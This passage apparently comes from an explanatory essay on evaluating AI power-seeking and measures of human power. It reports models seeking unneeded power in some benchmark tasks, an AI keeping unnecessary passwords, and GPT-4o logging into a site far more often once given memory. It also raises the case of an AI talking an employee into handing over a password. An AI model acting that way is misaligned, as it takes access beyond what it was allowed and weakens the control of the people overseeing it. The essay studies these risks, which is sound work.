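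For the same reason, a low rate on SysAdmin isn't evidence that a model has little power. It is some evidence about Carlsmith's question of whether AI systems will seek power because it is useful, but the tasks were short and extra power would have helped little with most of them. Models sought power in 8.7% of cases when they needed 16 to 20 turns for a task, and in 1.0% when they needed five or fewer. Harder tasks might therefore produce higher rates, though some of this increase may be due to confusion.

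### Long periods, other people and unknown means

An AI that kept one unnecessary password a week would have 52 by the end of a year, but it might well keep none in a run of ten tasks. Azarm and colleagues recommend tests that last for days or weeks. Yang and colleagues looked only three moves ahead, so their scores don't reflect any obstacle further away.

The estimates also capture little of how people respond to each other or to an AI. Yang's bystander never learned to keep out of the assistant's way, just as the simulated human in Harris's maze never learned to avoid the dead end. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they haven't studied how one person can affect another's power. Song and colleagues note that their measure leaves out influence over what other agents believe and decide. For example, a test on a simulated website with no employees would not measure an AI's ability to talk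 an employee into handing over a password.

Small changes to an AI can also reveal abilities it didn't seem to have. On the modified shopping site, GPT-4o never logged in when it had no memory of its previous step, but it logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember one step. A low score would have been accurate for the version without memory but would have badly underestimated what the same model could do after a trivial upgrade.

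Heitzig and Potham's metric can account for means that a person doesn't know about. If the AI predicts that Mara will never find the lever in her cellar, the lever adds nothing to her power, and the AI has a reason to tell her about it. But if the AI wrongly predicts that she will find it, the AI will count her as having control of the gate and have no reason to tell her. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, especially of how people behave, so that the AI would believe it had given people power when it hadn't.
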